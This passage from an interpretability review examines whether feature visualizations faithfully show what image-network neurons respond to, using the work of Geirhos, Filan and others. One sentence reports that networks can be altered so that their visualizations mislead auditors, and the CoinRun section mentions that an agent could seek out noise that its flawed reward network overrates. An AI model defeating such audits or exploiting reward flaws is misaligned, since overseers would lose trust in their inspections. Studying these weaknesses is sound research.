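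The same is true of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Filan notes that the clusterability experiments cover only image classifiers. The visualization score would be hard to apply to a language model, because searches for text that activates a neuron often get stuck. It would be easier to apply to a vision transformer, since the program can still adjust the input pixel by pixel.

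## Does the optimized image show how neurons respond to natural images?

Visualization scores, even if reproduced by another team, describe how neurons respond to optimized images, which look quite unlike the photographs the networks were trained on. Researchers mostly want to know how neurons respond to photographs. One way to check whether an optimized image shows this is to run it back through the network and compare the activations it causes with those that photographs cause.

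### Following the image through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They chose neurons in the last layer because each stands for one class, so we know what it should detect. If the image optimized for the "cat" neuron contains what makes the network recognize cats, it should excite roughly the same paw and fur detectors in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

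At each layer, the team used Spearman correlation to measure how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, which is about the most similarity one could hope for
- two photographs of different classes, which is the similarity to expect from unrelated images
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

They then put the third similarity on a scale set by the other two:

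r = (s<sub>vis</sub> − s<sub>diff</sub>) / (s<sub>same</sub> − s<sub>diff</sub>)

r is 1 when the visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 when it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if the correlation were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the visualization and photographs of its class, r would be 0.1.

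InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. The team therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, r is close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a cat photograph are about as similar to those for a picture of a pizza as to those for a cat visualization. The similarity between the visualization and the photograph rises only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

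A mismatch in the earliest layers may not matter much, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges and textures from a photograph. A mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, because their neurons supposedly respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain those parts. The rise near the end is less reassuring than it looks, because the optimization forces the "cat" neuron to respond, so the activations just before it have to become somewhat cat-like whatever happened in earlier layers.

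The ordinary unfamiliarity of a new photograph doesn't explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two reference similarities with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but new photographs that networks classify less accurately, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these datasets were still much more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, the visualizations may differ from the training images far more than anything in NINCO does.

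The team correlated activations position by position, using all 802,816 values in the largest layer (64 channels, each a grid of 112 by 112). Two images with the same features in different places would therefore look dissimilar, a limitation the team don't discuss. Photographs of one class often share a layout, with the object near the centre, while optimized images tend to repeat a feature all over the picture. Some of the gap may come from this difference in layout, and summing the activations in each channel before correlating them would show how much. The result also comes from one network and one standard way of making the images, and the team acknowledge that other networks might behave differently.

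### Why passing the check isn't enough

A visualization that fails this check is unreliable evidence of how the network processes photographs, but one that passes can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose a neuron responds to the grass and not to the cow. If its visualization is a realistic cow on grass, the image will pass because it excites mostly the same neurons as the photographs do, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows.

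The team ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does so for a method that starts from a photograph x<sub>0</sub> instead of noise, and maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x<sub>0</sub>)‖

Here a(x) is the activation of the target, and h(x) is the list of activations in an earlier layer. The penalty makes the network process the new image much as it processes the photograph. If λ is zero, the image comes to resemble an ordinary visualization, and if λ is very large, the photograph hardly changes. With a moderate λ, the images were on average more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another. Conventional visualizations again did poorly.

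The similarity is high partly because the method starts from a photograph and rewards natural activations. The paper also includes a good example of how such images can mislead. When the program exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it added features of a school bus, although the original photograph strongly inhibited the "school bus" neuron. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana.

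More recent work has mostly used other tests. Görgün and colleagues checked whether a network assigns each image to the class it was optimized for:

| Network | Standard Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16, a vision transformer | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |

They also mapped ResNet-50's activations just before the output for images of five dog breeds. The standard visualizations for all five breeds landed on a single point, away from every photograph, while VITAL's landed among photographs of the right breed. So in some networks, standard visualizations may differ from photographs even in the last layers, where the InceptionV1 images had become more similar to photographs. VITAL's success is less surprising because the method explicitly matches the activations of photographs. Its main experiments don't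 include the layer-by-layer check.

Neither do those of Zhou and colleagues, whose method uses a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. Looking realistic may not be enough, because *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that hidden neurons in the classifier InceptionV3 respond differently to photographs and to images generated by Stable Diffusion. The difference appeared again with another classifier, dataset and image generator. These experiments didn't involve feature visualizations, but they are a good reason to run the check on any method that relies on a diffusion model.

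### What the extremes leave open

Suppose the optimization worked perfectly, so that we had the images that activate a neuron most and least, and knew both activations. How well could we predict the neuron's response to any other image?

Geirhos and colleagues call any rule for making such predictions a decoder. It takes the two images and their activations, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, and returns a prediction for every possible input. They judge a decoder by its largest error on any input.

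A decoder that ignores the images and always predicts (f<sub>min</sub> + f<sub>max</sub>)/2, the value halfway between the extremes, is never wrong by more than half the range. The team prove that, for neural networks in general, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any decoder and any visualization, there is a network with exactly that visualization for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

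A network with one input pixel is enough to see why. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and consider two neurons:

A(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

B(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

| Brightness | Neuron A | Neuron B | Halfway guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

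Both neurons respond least to black, with an activation of 0, and most to white, with an activation of 1. Their visualizations are identical, so a decoder has to make the same predictions for both. For a mid-grey pixel, one neuron's activation is 0.1 and the other's is 0.9. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for each neuron, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. The decoder can't determine whether a neuron's response to grey is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

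Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.001 and 0.999 raises the unavoidable error to 0.499. The proof uses functions that, at the halfway point, are either still at their minimum or already at their maximum, which makes the error exactly 0.5. If most photographs were mid-grey in this sense, neuron A would hardly respond to any of them and neuron B would respond strongly to nearly all of them.

Knowing something about the function in advance might help. The team considered a series of assumptions about it, from none to very strong ones. "No" in the table means that no decoder can guarantee success.

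| What we know about the function | Can a decoder predict its values, exactly or approximately? | Can it tell whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes average error on some task | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate L (Lipschitz) | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
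| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never bends downwards (convex) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are easy, because two points determine a straight line and one point determines a constant. Some of the other rows have exceptions.

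For convex functions, the team prove only that the error can be at least a quarter of the range, but it can be close to half. For example, the functions x and max(0, 100x − 99) are both convex and have the same extremes at 0 and 1, but at x = 0.99 they equal 0.99 and 0.

A limit on the rate of change helps if it is tight. If a function goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and can't change faster than a rate of 1, it has to be a straight line. If the limit is 2, the function can stay flat for half the interval and then rise, so the decoder again has to guess halfway. Adversarial examples suggest that the output of an ordinary image classifier can change very fast.

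The result for affine functions depends on how the search limits the image. Suppose one neuron computes the brightness of the left pixel, and another computes 1 minus the brightness of the right pixel. An image that is white on the left and black on the right gives both neurons their maximum of 1, and the reverse image gives both their minimum of 0. But the same two neurons respond differently when both pixels are white, with activations of 1 and 0 respectively. This ambiguity disappears if the search limits the norm of the whole image, because the best image is then a scaled copy of the neuron's weights. The team note that regularization might also make visualizations of affine functions more reliable.

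Photographs that strongly excite a neuron would pass the layer-by-layer check almost by definition, but two neurons can respond most strongly to the same five photographs and still respond differently to the rest. The theorem is an argument against relying on extremes of any kind, whether the images are photographs or optimized.

### Does the theorem describe trained networks?

The theorem proves that misleading neurons are possible, but it doesn't show that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues accept this. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, but say that estimating how often this happens would require solving large open problems in learning theory.

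In practice, people who look at a neuron's visualization can predict better than chance which of two photographs excites the neuron more strongly, though *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that they predict even better when shown example photographs instead. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a person's expectations to fit particular neurons. But nobody currently has a way to know in advance which neurons those are.

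The theory suggests that neurons closer to linear should be easier to interpret. The team looked for signs of this in 84 InceptionV1 neurons by measuring how much the gradient changed direction during the search. Neurons whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. How far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability. The team describe the evidence as very preliminary.

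So the theorem rules out a guarantee but is a poor guide to how often visualizations mislead. The layer-by-layer check is more informative about that, because it measures a real network that nobody designed to be deceptive. (Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its ordinary behaviour stays almost the same, which makes visualizations unreliable for auditing a network that someone else trained.)

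### Causes and correlates

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a good reason for optimizing images, which is that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The photographs that most activate a dog detector may be full of grass, but a search that starts from noise should add grass only if grass itself raises the activation.

Optimization finds what causes neurons to activate, which is an advantage over collecting photographs, but these causes may not be the ones at work in photographs. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm makes it sound, but tells you little about what sets it off in a fire. *Feature Visualization* itself describes the noisy patterns in unregularized images as "kind of cheating", because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life.

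Regularizers reduce patterns that excite neurons but don't occur in natural images. However, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that strong regularization, while making the image more realistic, may bring back misleading correlates, such as the grass around a cow. Weaker regularization makes these less likely, but the image then has less to do with the network's normal use. Realistic images pass the layer-by-layer check most easily, and they are also the most likely to contain such correlates. A method that did well on the check could therefore lose some of optimization's advantage of separating what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies the cause.

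Neither side recommends relying on visualizations alone. *Feature Visualization* presents them as one tool among several. Geirhos and colleagues call them useful and recommend them for exploration but not confirmation. They advise always using them alongside other methods, such as dataset examples.

Bladon and Bent use optimized images in roughly this way for whole brain regions. They optimized images for seven visual regions in a model that predicts brain activity. The patterns grew larger and more complex from each early visual area to the next, and images for three later regions contained faces, straight-edged lines, and streaks suggesting motion. This matches what neuroscientists already knew about those regions, so the images served as a qualitative test of the model. Bladon and Bent say claims about the brain itself would need further evidence, such as from showing the optimized images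 to people.

### What this implies for a group's score

Nobody appears to have run the layer-by-layer check on the images behind Hod and colleagues' group scores, so applying these results to them is an inference. A group's score contains even less information than the extremes the theorem allows, because it is a single number reached on one image that may be far from anything in the training data.

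Visualizations often push neurons beyond their normal range. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations activated neurons in ResNet-50 much more strongly than photographs did. The gap was smaller in a version of the network trained to resist adversarial examples, where some photographs activated a neuron slightly more than its visualization did.

The danger for a group is that its neurons might share an unnatural trigger without sharing a natural feature. Suppose a car detector and a dog detector both happen to respond strongly to fine stripes that no photograph contains. Compare them with two ordinary car detectors that ignore the stripes:

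| Image | Car detector and dog detector | Two car detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a car | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Fine stripes | 20 + 20 = 40 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Best score | 40 | 16 |

The mismatched pair scores two and a half times as high. Dividing each neuron's response by its own maximum doesn't solve the problem. The stripes are the best image for both neurons in the mismatched pair, so both pairs would get a perfect 1.

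The random shifts and rescaling that Hod and colleagues used would suppress some of these patterns, but not necessarily all. If every neuron in a layer responds to the same stripes, random groups gain as much from them as the clusters do. Such patterns can therefore produce a false result only if neurons in the same cluster share them more often than randomly chosen neurons do.

A pattern that unnaturally excites earlier neurons could plausibly excite a whole cluster based on weights, because the cluster's neurons share those inputs. The objection is weaker for clusters based on activations, because their neurons' responses to real photographs are correlated, but this evidence comes from the clustering and not from the score. An unnatural trigger is therefore a more serious worry for the weight-based clusters, even though their scores can't be circular.

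A high score also doesn't show that a group responds often. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that, for one feature of a model that generates images in many steps, the strongest visualization came from a stage at which the feature was active less often.

The check of Geirhos and colleagues uses photographs of one class, but groups of hidden neurons have no class label. A researcher could instead use the photographs that most excite the group. The similarity among those photographs would define 1 on the scale, and their similarity to randomly chosen photographs would define 0. If the optimized images for clusters came no closer to 1 than those for random groups, the clusters' higher scores would be weak evidence about natural features. A test that takes even less work is to divide the group's highest total on any photograph by its score on the optimized image. In the example, the result is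 20% for the mismatched pair and 100% for the two car detectors.

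## How much of a clear image comes from the method and not from the network?

A successful visualization seems to combine a strong response from the target with an image that a person can recognize. The response depends only on the network and the image, but clarity also depends on the constraints the researcher put on the search. A clearer picture therefore isn't necessarily better evidence about the network.

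### A clearer image usually scores lower

Suppose a program could choose among only three images and had to maximize a(x) − λR(x), where a is the activation and R measures how jagged the image is. With invented numbers, the objective would be:

| Image | Activation | R | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 12 | 10 | **12** | 4 | −8 |
| Jumble of eyes and fur | 8 | 4 | 8 | **4.8** | 0 |
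| Dog's face | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 | **3** |

Without a penalty, the program picks the static, which gives an activation of 12. As the penalty grows, it picks the jumble, at 8, and then the dog's face, at 5, even though the network does not change.

If the program always finds the highest-scoring image, a heavier penalty on jaggedness never makes that image more jagged, because it lowers the scores of jagged images more than those of smooth ones. A heavier penalty also never raises the image's activation. If the new image had a higher activation and was no more jagged than the old one, it would already have scored higher under the lighter penalty.

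Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off in a vision transformer by removing parts of MACO and of the standard Fourier method. They used FID, which compares the activations that generated images and photographs produce in a separate classifier. A lower FID means the images are more like photographs.

| Method | FID | Raw class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without random crops | 299 | 8.2 |
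| MACO without random crops or added noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without random transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, removing constraints raised the activation score and made the images less realistic. But the full version of MACO did better than the full Fourier method on both measures, so a better method can sometimes make images more realistic without lowering activation.

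Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, found a similar mixture when they used a diffusion model to edit photographs so that they would excite particular regions of the human brain. Their images had a lower FID than those of an earlier method, BrainACTIV, for all seven regions in their main comparison. The predicted activation rose more than with BrainACTIV in three regions, less in three, and by the same amount in one. (A model predicted these activations, so they aren't measurements of anyone's response to the new images.)

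Maximizing an activation doesn't guarantee that the resulting image excites the neuron more than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared images generated for 90 hidden neurons of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that most excite each neuron. They measured the AUC, the probability that a generated image excites the neuron more than one of those photographs does. It was 0.31 for the Fourier method, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL, although VITAL matches reference photographs instead of maximizing the activation. The Fourier method and MACO may have scored low because they optimized small random crops, which may excite the neuron more than the whole image does. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations excited ResNet-50 neurons much more than photographs did, so the result evidently depends on the settings.

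### What the prior contributes

*Feature Visualization* arranges methods on a spectrum from search without regularization, which produces adversarial noise, to looking through photographs from the dataset. Learned priors are close to the photographs end, and the paper warns that with them it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. For example, if a neuron responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs may well draw a whole dog, because that is where fur usually appears.

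Zhou and colleagues sample images by combining a diffusion model with the activation of the target feature. If a researcher sets the weight of the activation to zero, the network being studied has no influence, and the method produces ordinary natural images that are clear but contain no information about the feature.

A clear image is weaker evidence that a neuron detects a single recognizable feature if the method often produces clear images for neurons that don't. Suppose a weakly regularized method gives a clear image for 40% of neurons that detect such a feature and 5% of neurons that don't. A clear image then multiplies the odds that the neuron detects one by 8. If a method with a strong prior gives clear images for 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, a clear image multiplies the odds by only 1.2. An unclear image from that method is more informative, because it divides the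 odds by 4, compared with 1.6 for the weakly regularized method. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because researchers rarely know in advance what a neuron detects.

Zhou and colleagues also show that a feature's activation can leave much of an image's content undetermined. They guided the diffusion model with both the activation of one feature and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They kept the text fixed and varied how strongly it influenced the image. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed substantially. They present this as an argument against guiding the images with text, but it is also a reason for caution about a natural-image prior, which could likewise add content that the activation doesn't determine.

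An experiment with VITAL shows that a prior can add something a person wants to see. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the usual version of the method produced a more complete mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues gave more weight to the activations that contributed to the class, the image showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores, which they believe the network uses. They describe a trade-off between the two versions, since the complete mushroom is easier for people to recognize but the partial one is probably more faithful to the network's reasoning.

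### Do measures of image quality test faithfulness?

An image is faithful if it shows what drives the network's response. Most measures researchers use to compare new methods do not test faithfulness.

Fel and colleagues use three measures of image quality. FID and a "plausibility" score both measure how close an image is to real photographs of its class. Transferability is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. For images optimized for a ResNetV2 network, VGG-16 assigned 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the Fourier images to the intended class.

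This shows that MACO's images contain features that several networks associate with the class. But if a network recognized cows by the grass around them, a faithful image for its "cow" neuron would show only grass and do badly on all three measures. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images which reveal a network's spurious features may have to depart from natural images and could score lower.

Checking the images with the target network isn't enough either, because it can classify two methods' images almost equally well even when another model recognizes far more of one method's images. DenseNet-121 assigned all the images made with DeepInversion, a class visualization method, to the intended class, but CLIP recognized only 10% of them. With VITAL's images of the same network, DenseNet-121 assigned 99.9% to the intended class and CLIP recognized 59%.

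In another test, Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs of other classes into the references that VITAL uses. It normally uses 50 photographs per class.

| Photographs from other classes | Recognized by ResNet-50, the target | Recognized by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61% | 73 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56% | 87 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47% | 113 |

The target network recognized nearly all the images in every condition, but the images became steadily less recognizable to CLIP across conditions. The network and the class stayed the same, so the loss of clarity came entirely from the choice of reference photographs.

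The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is fairer in one respect because all the methods reached similar activations, so none could win by producing an attractive image unrelated to the feature. But the two automatic measures of quality rate an image without using the network, and they don't always agree. Averaged over 100 features, MACO did better than the text-based method on one measure (0.42 to 0.33) and clearly worse on the other (4.5 to 6.7).

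Their raters also described what each set of images had in common, and the descriptions agreed most closely for the new method. This is good evidence that people see something consistent in the images, but it doesn't show that the feature responds to the same thing in other images. One could test this by adding the described object to photographs, or removing it, and measuring whether the activation changes as expected.

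### When a clear image shows only part of the answer

A neuron can respond to several visual forms of one concept, which Nguyen and colleagues call facets. Their "movie theater" neuron responds to rows of seats in front of a stage, and also to the outside of the building by day or night. A clear picture of the seats would show one facet accurately, but nobody could infer from it that the neuron also responds to the outside of the building.

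An ordinary search may also mix facets, so that one part of an image for "bell pepper" becomes a red pepper and another part a green one. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by starting each search from the average of several similar photographs, which gave clearer pictures with more natural colours.

Part of the result therefore comes from the starting image. The number of facets also depends on the researcher, since the clustering algorithm returns as many groups of photographs as it is set to return. The layout can come from the method too. Many optimized images contain scattered fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. To get a single object, Nguyen and colleagues first smoothed the image heavily, which produced one blurry shape, and then updated the centre more often than the edges. A single ostrich in the middle of the final image is therefore not evidence that the neuron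 responds most strongly to that layout.

The problem is worse for polysemantic neurons, because no single concept covers everything that excites them. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, which optimizing several different images revealed. A clear image of a cat would accurately show one thing that excites this neuron, but it could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the neuron is a cat detector.

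Görgün and colleagues found neurons in ResNet-50 that respond to unrelated features, including one for mattresses and race cars and another for burritos and dogs' bodies. MACO combined the unrelated features in one image. VITAL produced a separate image for each feature, but only after a clustering algorithm had sorted the reference images into groups, so its clear image of a mattress came partly from that sorting.

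For a group of neurons, though, polysemanticity may do less harm to the image. Suppose each of four neurons has an activation of 8 for cars and 10 for another feature that the other three don't respond to. An image of a car gives the group a total of 32, while an image of any one of the other features gives 10. The search would therefore tend to find the car, the feature the neurons share. The image would be a good guide to the group's coherence, though it would reveal little about what else its neurons respond to.

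### Random directions can look meaningful too

A neuron may not have a special role even if its picture looks meaningful. A good way to check is to make pictures for randomly chosen combinations of neurons and see whether they look meaningful too.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared single neurons with random directions in activation space, using real MNIST test images of handwritten digits instead of optimized images. The digits that most strongly activated a single neuron shared a feature, such as a diagonal stroke. The digits with the highest activation along a random direction also shared one, such as a loop at the lower left. The paper concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for studying what the network represents.

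*Feature Visualization* reports a less extreme result for larger image networks. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons. The paper's examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often either seems interpretable.

A study of the language model BERT provides actual rates. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their work, showed annotators sets of sentences and asked whether they could find a pattern:

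| How the sentences were chosen | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| They most excite a single coordinate (neuron) | 80% |
| They most excite a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The last row shows that the annotators didn't find patterns in just anything. The sentences for random directions probably did have something in common, because a network tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so the inputs furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. A direction can therefore show a real pattern even if it isn't special. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions), and the results may not carry over to optimized images.

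Judgments of clarity therefore need a control group as much as the visualization score does. Hod and colleagues compare the scores of true and random subclusters, and Filan prints examples of both kinds of image side by side. But the study's statistics use only the score and the network's output, so they don't show whether people find the images for true subclusters clearer. To find out, a researcher could mix the two kinds of image and ask people to rate their clarity without telling them which is which.

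### A network that prefers noise to coins

Another part of Filan's dissertation, on the video game CoinRun, contains the opposite case, a very strong response to an unrecognizable image. In CoinRun, a character has to reach a coin at the end of a level. Filan trained convolutional networks to predict the reward from two consecutive frames. The true reward is 10 if the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and fewer than 1% of the pairs in the training data had a reward.

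The networks seemed to learn this well. Always guessing the average reward would give a mean squared error of 0.92. On new data, the error was 0.046 for a network trained for 15 passes through the training set and 0.038 for one trained for 40.

Filan then searched for frames that would maximize the first network's prediction. Starting from random values and using the Fourier basis, the search reached predicted rewards of 200 to 1,200, with an average of 700. One pair of frames, which reached 724, contained sharp, high-contrast shapes in the same places in both frames, and their colours changed from pink and yellow to cyan. So the pair wasn't noise, but it contained no recognizable character or coin.

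A plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one didn't produce a high prediction, so the colours alone weren't enough. The arrangement of the pixels also mattered a great deal, since shuffling them in the optimized frames reduced the typical prediction to between 2 and 18. Even so, the shuffled frames could produce predictions comparable to those for a real success.

In a second experiment, Filan started from real frames in which the character reached the coin. Filan repeated the search with the character and the coin moved to one side, to check whether the network was just responding to the centre of the picture.

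| Optimization steps | Original frames | Character and coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 50 | 25 |
| 16 | 96 | 46 |
| 32 | 158 | 125 |
| 64 | 229 | 130 |
| 128 | 1,401 | 1,217 |

In both cases, a fuzzy patch appeared around the character and the coin and then spread. By step 128, nearly all of each frame looked like random pixels, and the predictions were about 140 and 120 times the highest reward in the game. The early patches are more informative than the final images because their position shows that the network was sensitive to that area.

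### What the edited frames and probes added

The noisy images suggested testing the networks on frames made of random pixels. Filan also edited 16 real successes by hand. In one version, the character and the coin were further to the left. In the other, the coin was above the character, who jumped up to reach it. The average predictions were:

| Frames | Trained 15 times through the data | Trained 40 times through the data |
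|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Character jumps up to the coin | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two different frames of random pixels | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| The same random frame twice | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The correct prediction for every edited success is 10, because the character still reaches the coin. A network that represented the distance between the character and the coin, and used it properly, would have got these right. Both networks predicted almost no reward when the coin was in an unusual position and a large reward for meaningless static.

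Filan also trained linear probes to predict the distance between the character and the coin from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. On frames where the coin was visible, the best probe for each network had an error of a little under 0.9, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average. In the last hidden layer, the probes did no better than guessing. So the networks contained some information about distance, but not a precise linear representation of it.

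The probes are weaker evidence than the edited frames. They used the average activation of each channel, which discards the positions of things in the frame. The last layer also doesn't need the distance, only whether the character has reached the coin. Filan adds that the networks might represent some unusual function of the distance, and that the initial conclusion may be "too hasty". As a check, Filan trained networks to estimate the average distance between dots of the same colour. Probes for the individual distances again removed only about half the error, even though the task depends on distance.

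Filan concludes that the CoinRun networks don't adequately represent the relevant features, and suggests that it may be wrong to assume that networks represent comprehensible features as directions. The edited frames support the narrower conclusion well, but a case study of a few small networks can't support the broader one. The networks may have learned a comprehensible but inadequate feature, such as a character standing next to a coin on the ground.

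### What an unclear image leaves open

The noise by itself doesn't show that the networks lacked the concept of reaching a coin. A network could compute 10c + 1,400n, where c is 1 if the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and n measures a noisy pattern that never occurs in the game. It would predict every real reward perfectly and handle the edited frames correctly. Activation maximization would still produce noise, because the noisy pattern has 140 times the weight of the coin.

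An unclear image with a high score shows that something other than the recognizable concept can raise the output. This matters if anyone plans to use the network outside its training data. Filan points out that an agent with such a reward network might seek out random noise instead of doing anything useful. But to find out whether the network lacks the concept, a researcher has to vary the concept itself, as with the edited frames.

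An unclear image with a low score is even weaker evidence, because the search may have failed. Filan encountered this after training a network to give optimized images a reward of 0. Searches from scratch then ended with predictions of about 0, probably because ReLU had set the last layer's activations to zero and no gradient could reach the image. The network still responded to some inputs, since it gave real successes an average prediction of 8.9.

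Searches that started from real frames worked better on this network, and some of the results looked more meaningful than before, with yellow pixels where the coin had been and a pale smudge like a smeared character. But the network gave the frames with the jumping character an average reward of only 0.03, and its best probe for distance had an error of 1.22, worse than the original network's 0.86. The extra training may have made the images clearer, but there is no evidence that it improved the network's representation of the coin.

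## Do feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron responds to?

An image can inform or mislead people about a neuron whether it looks clear or strange. Several teams have tested this directly by showing people images that excite a neuron and asking them to predict how it responds to other images.

### The forced-choice task

In the usual version, a participant sees two sets of reference images. The nine on one side of the screen excite a neuron very strongly, and the nine on the other produce its lowest activations. These reference images are either feature visualizations or photographs. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the neuron's range, and the participant picks the one they think excites the neuron more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

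Prediction is a reasonable test because someone who knows what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. The network determines the right answer, so the result doesn't depend on whether participants find the images attractive or feel they understand them. But people can sometimes guess correctly without help, so the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

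The task covers only single neurons and, in its basic form, only their most extreme responses. Telling the photographs that activate a neuron most from those that activate it least is about the easiest test possible. Participants can also answer correctly with only a partial understanding of the neuron. If a neuron responds to both burritos and dogs, someone who has noticed only the dogs will be right whenever the test photograph shows a dog.

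### Photographs beat visualizations

Borowski and colleagues were the first to run this experiment on hidden neurons, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1 and made the visualizations with the standard 2017 method. Ten people took part in one experiment and 23 in another.

| Reference images | Accuracy with visualizations | Accuracy with photographs |
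|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One highest only (23 people) | about 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so the visualizations clearly helped. But photographs worked better, which surprised the team, who had included them only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Accuracy with visualizations differed by ten percentage points between the two experiments, so the 82% isn't a precise estimate.

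Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. An unlucky choice of neurons doesn't seem to explain it either, because accuracy was only slightly higher for neurons picked because their visualizations looked easy to interpret, and the difference wasn't significant. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualizations were, and a few called them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph.

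### Predicting the effect of a change

If optimized images isolate the cause of a neuron's response better than photographs do, people who see them should be better at predicting how covering part of a photograph changes that response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 online participants and two of the researchers.

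The experiment used photographs that strongly excite a neuron in InceptionV1. Each photograph appeared in two copies, both with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed to make the neuron's activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the neuron more.

Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with visualizations, so the visualizations improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy was also 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Without any reference images, always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time.

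Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The squares may have contributed, because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover a feature of another shape. The experiment also doesn't show that optimization fails to find what drives a neuron, since a visualization could contain exactly that in a form people can't use. But the visualizations didn't give people the promised advantage over photographs.

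### Newer networks and harder questions

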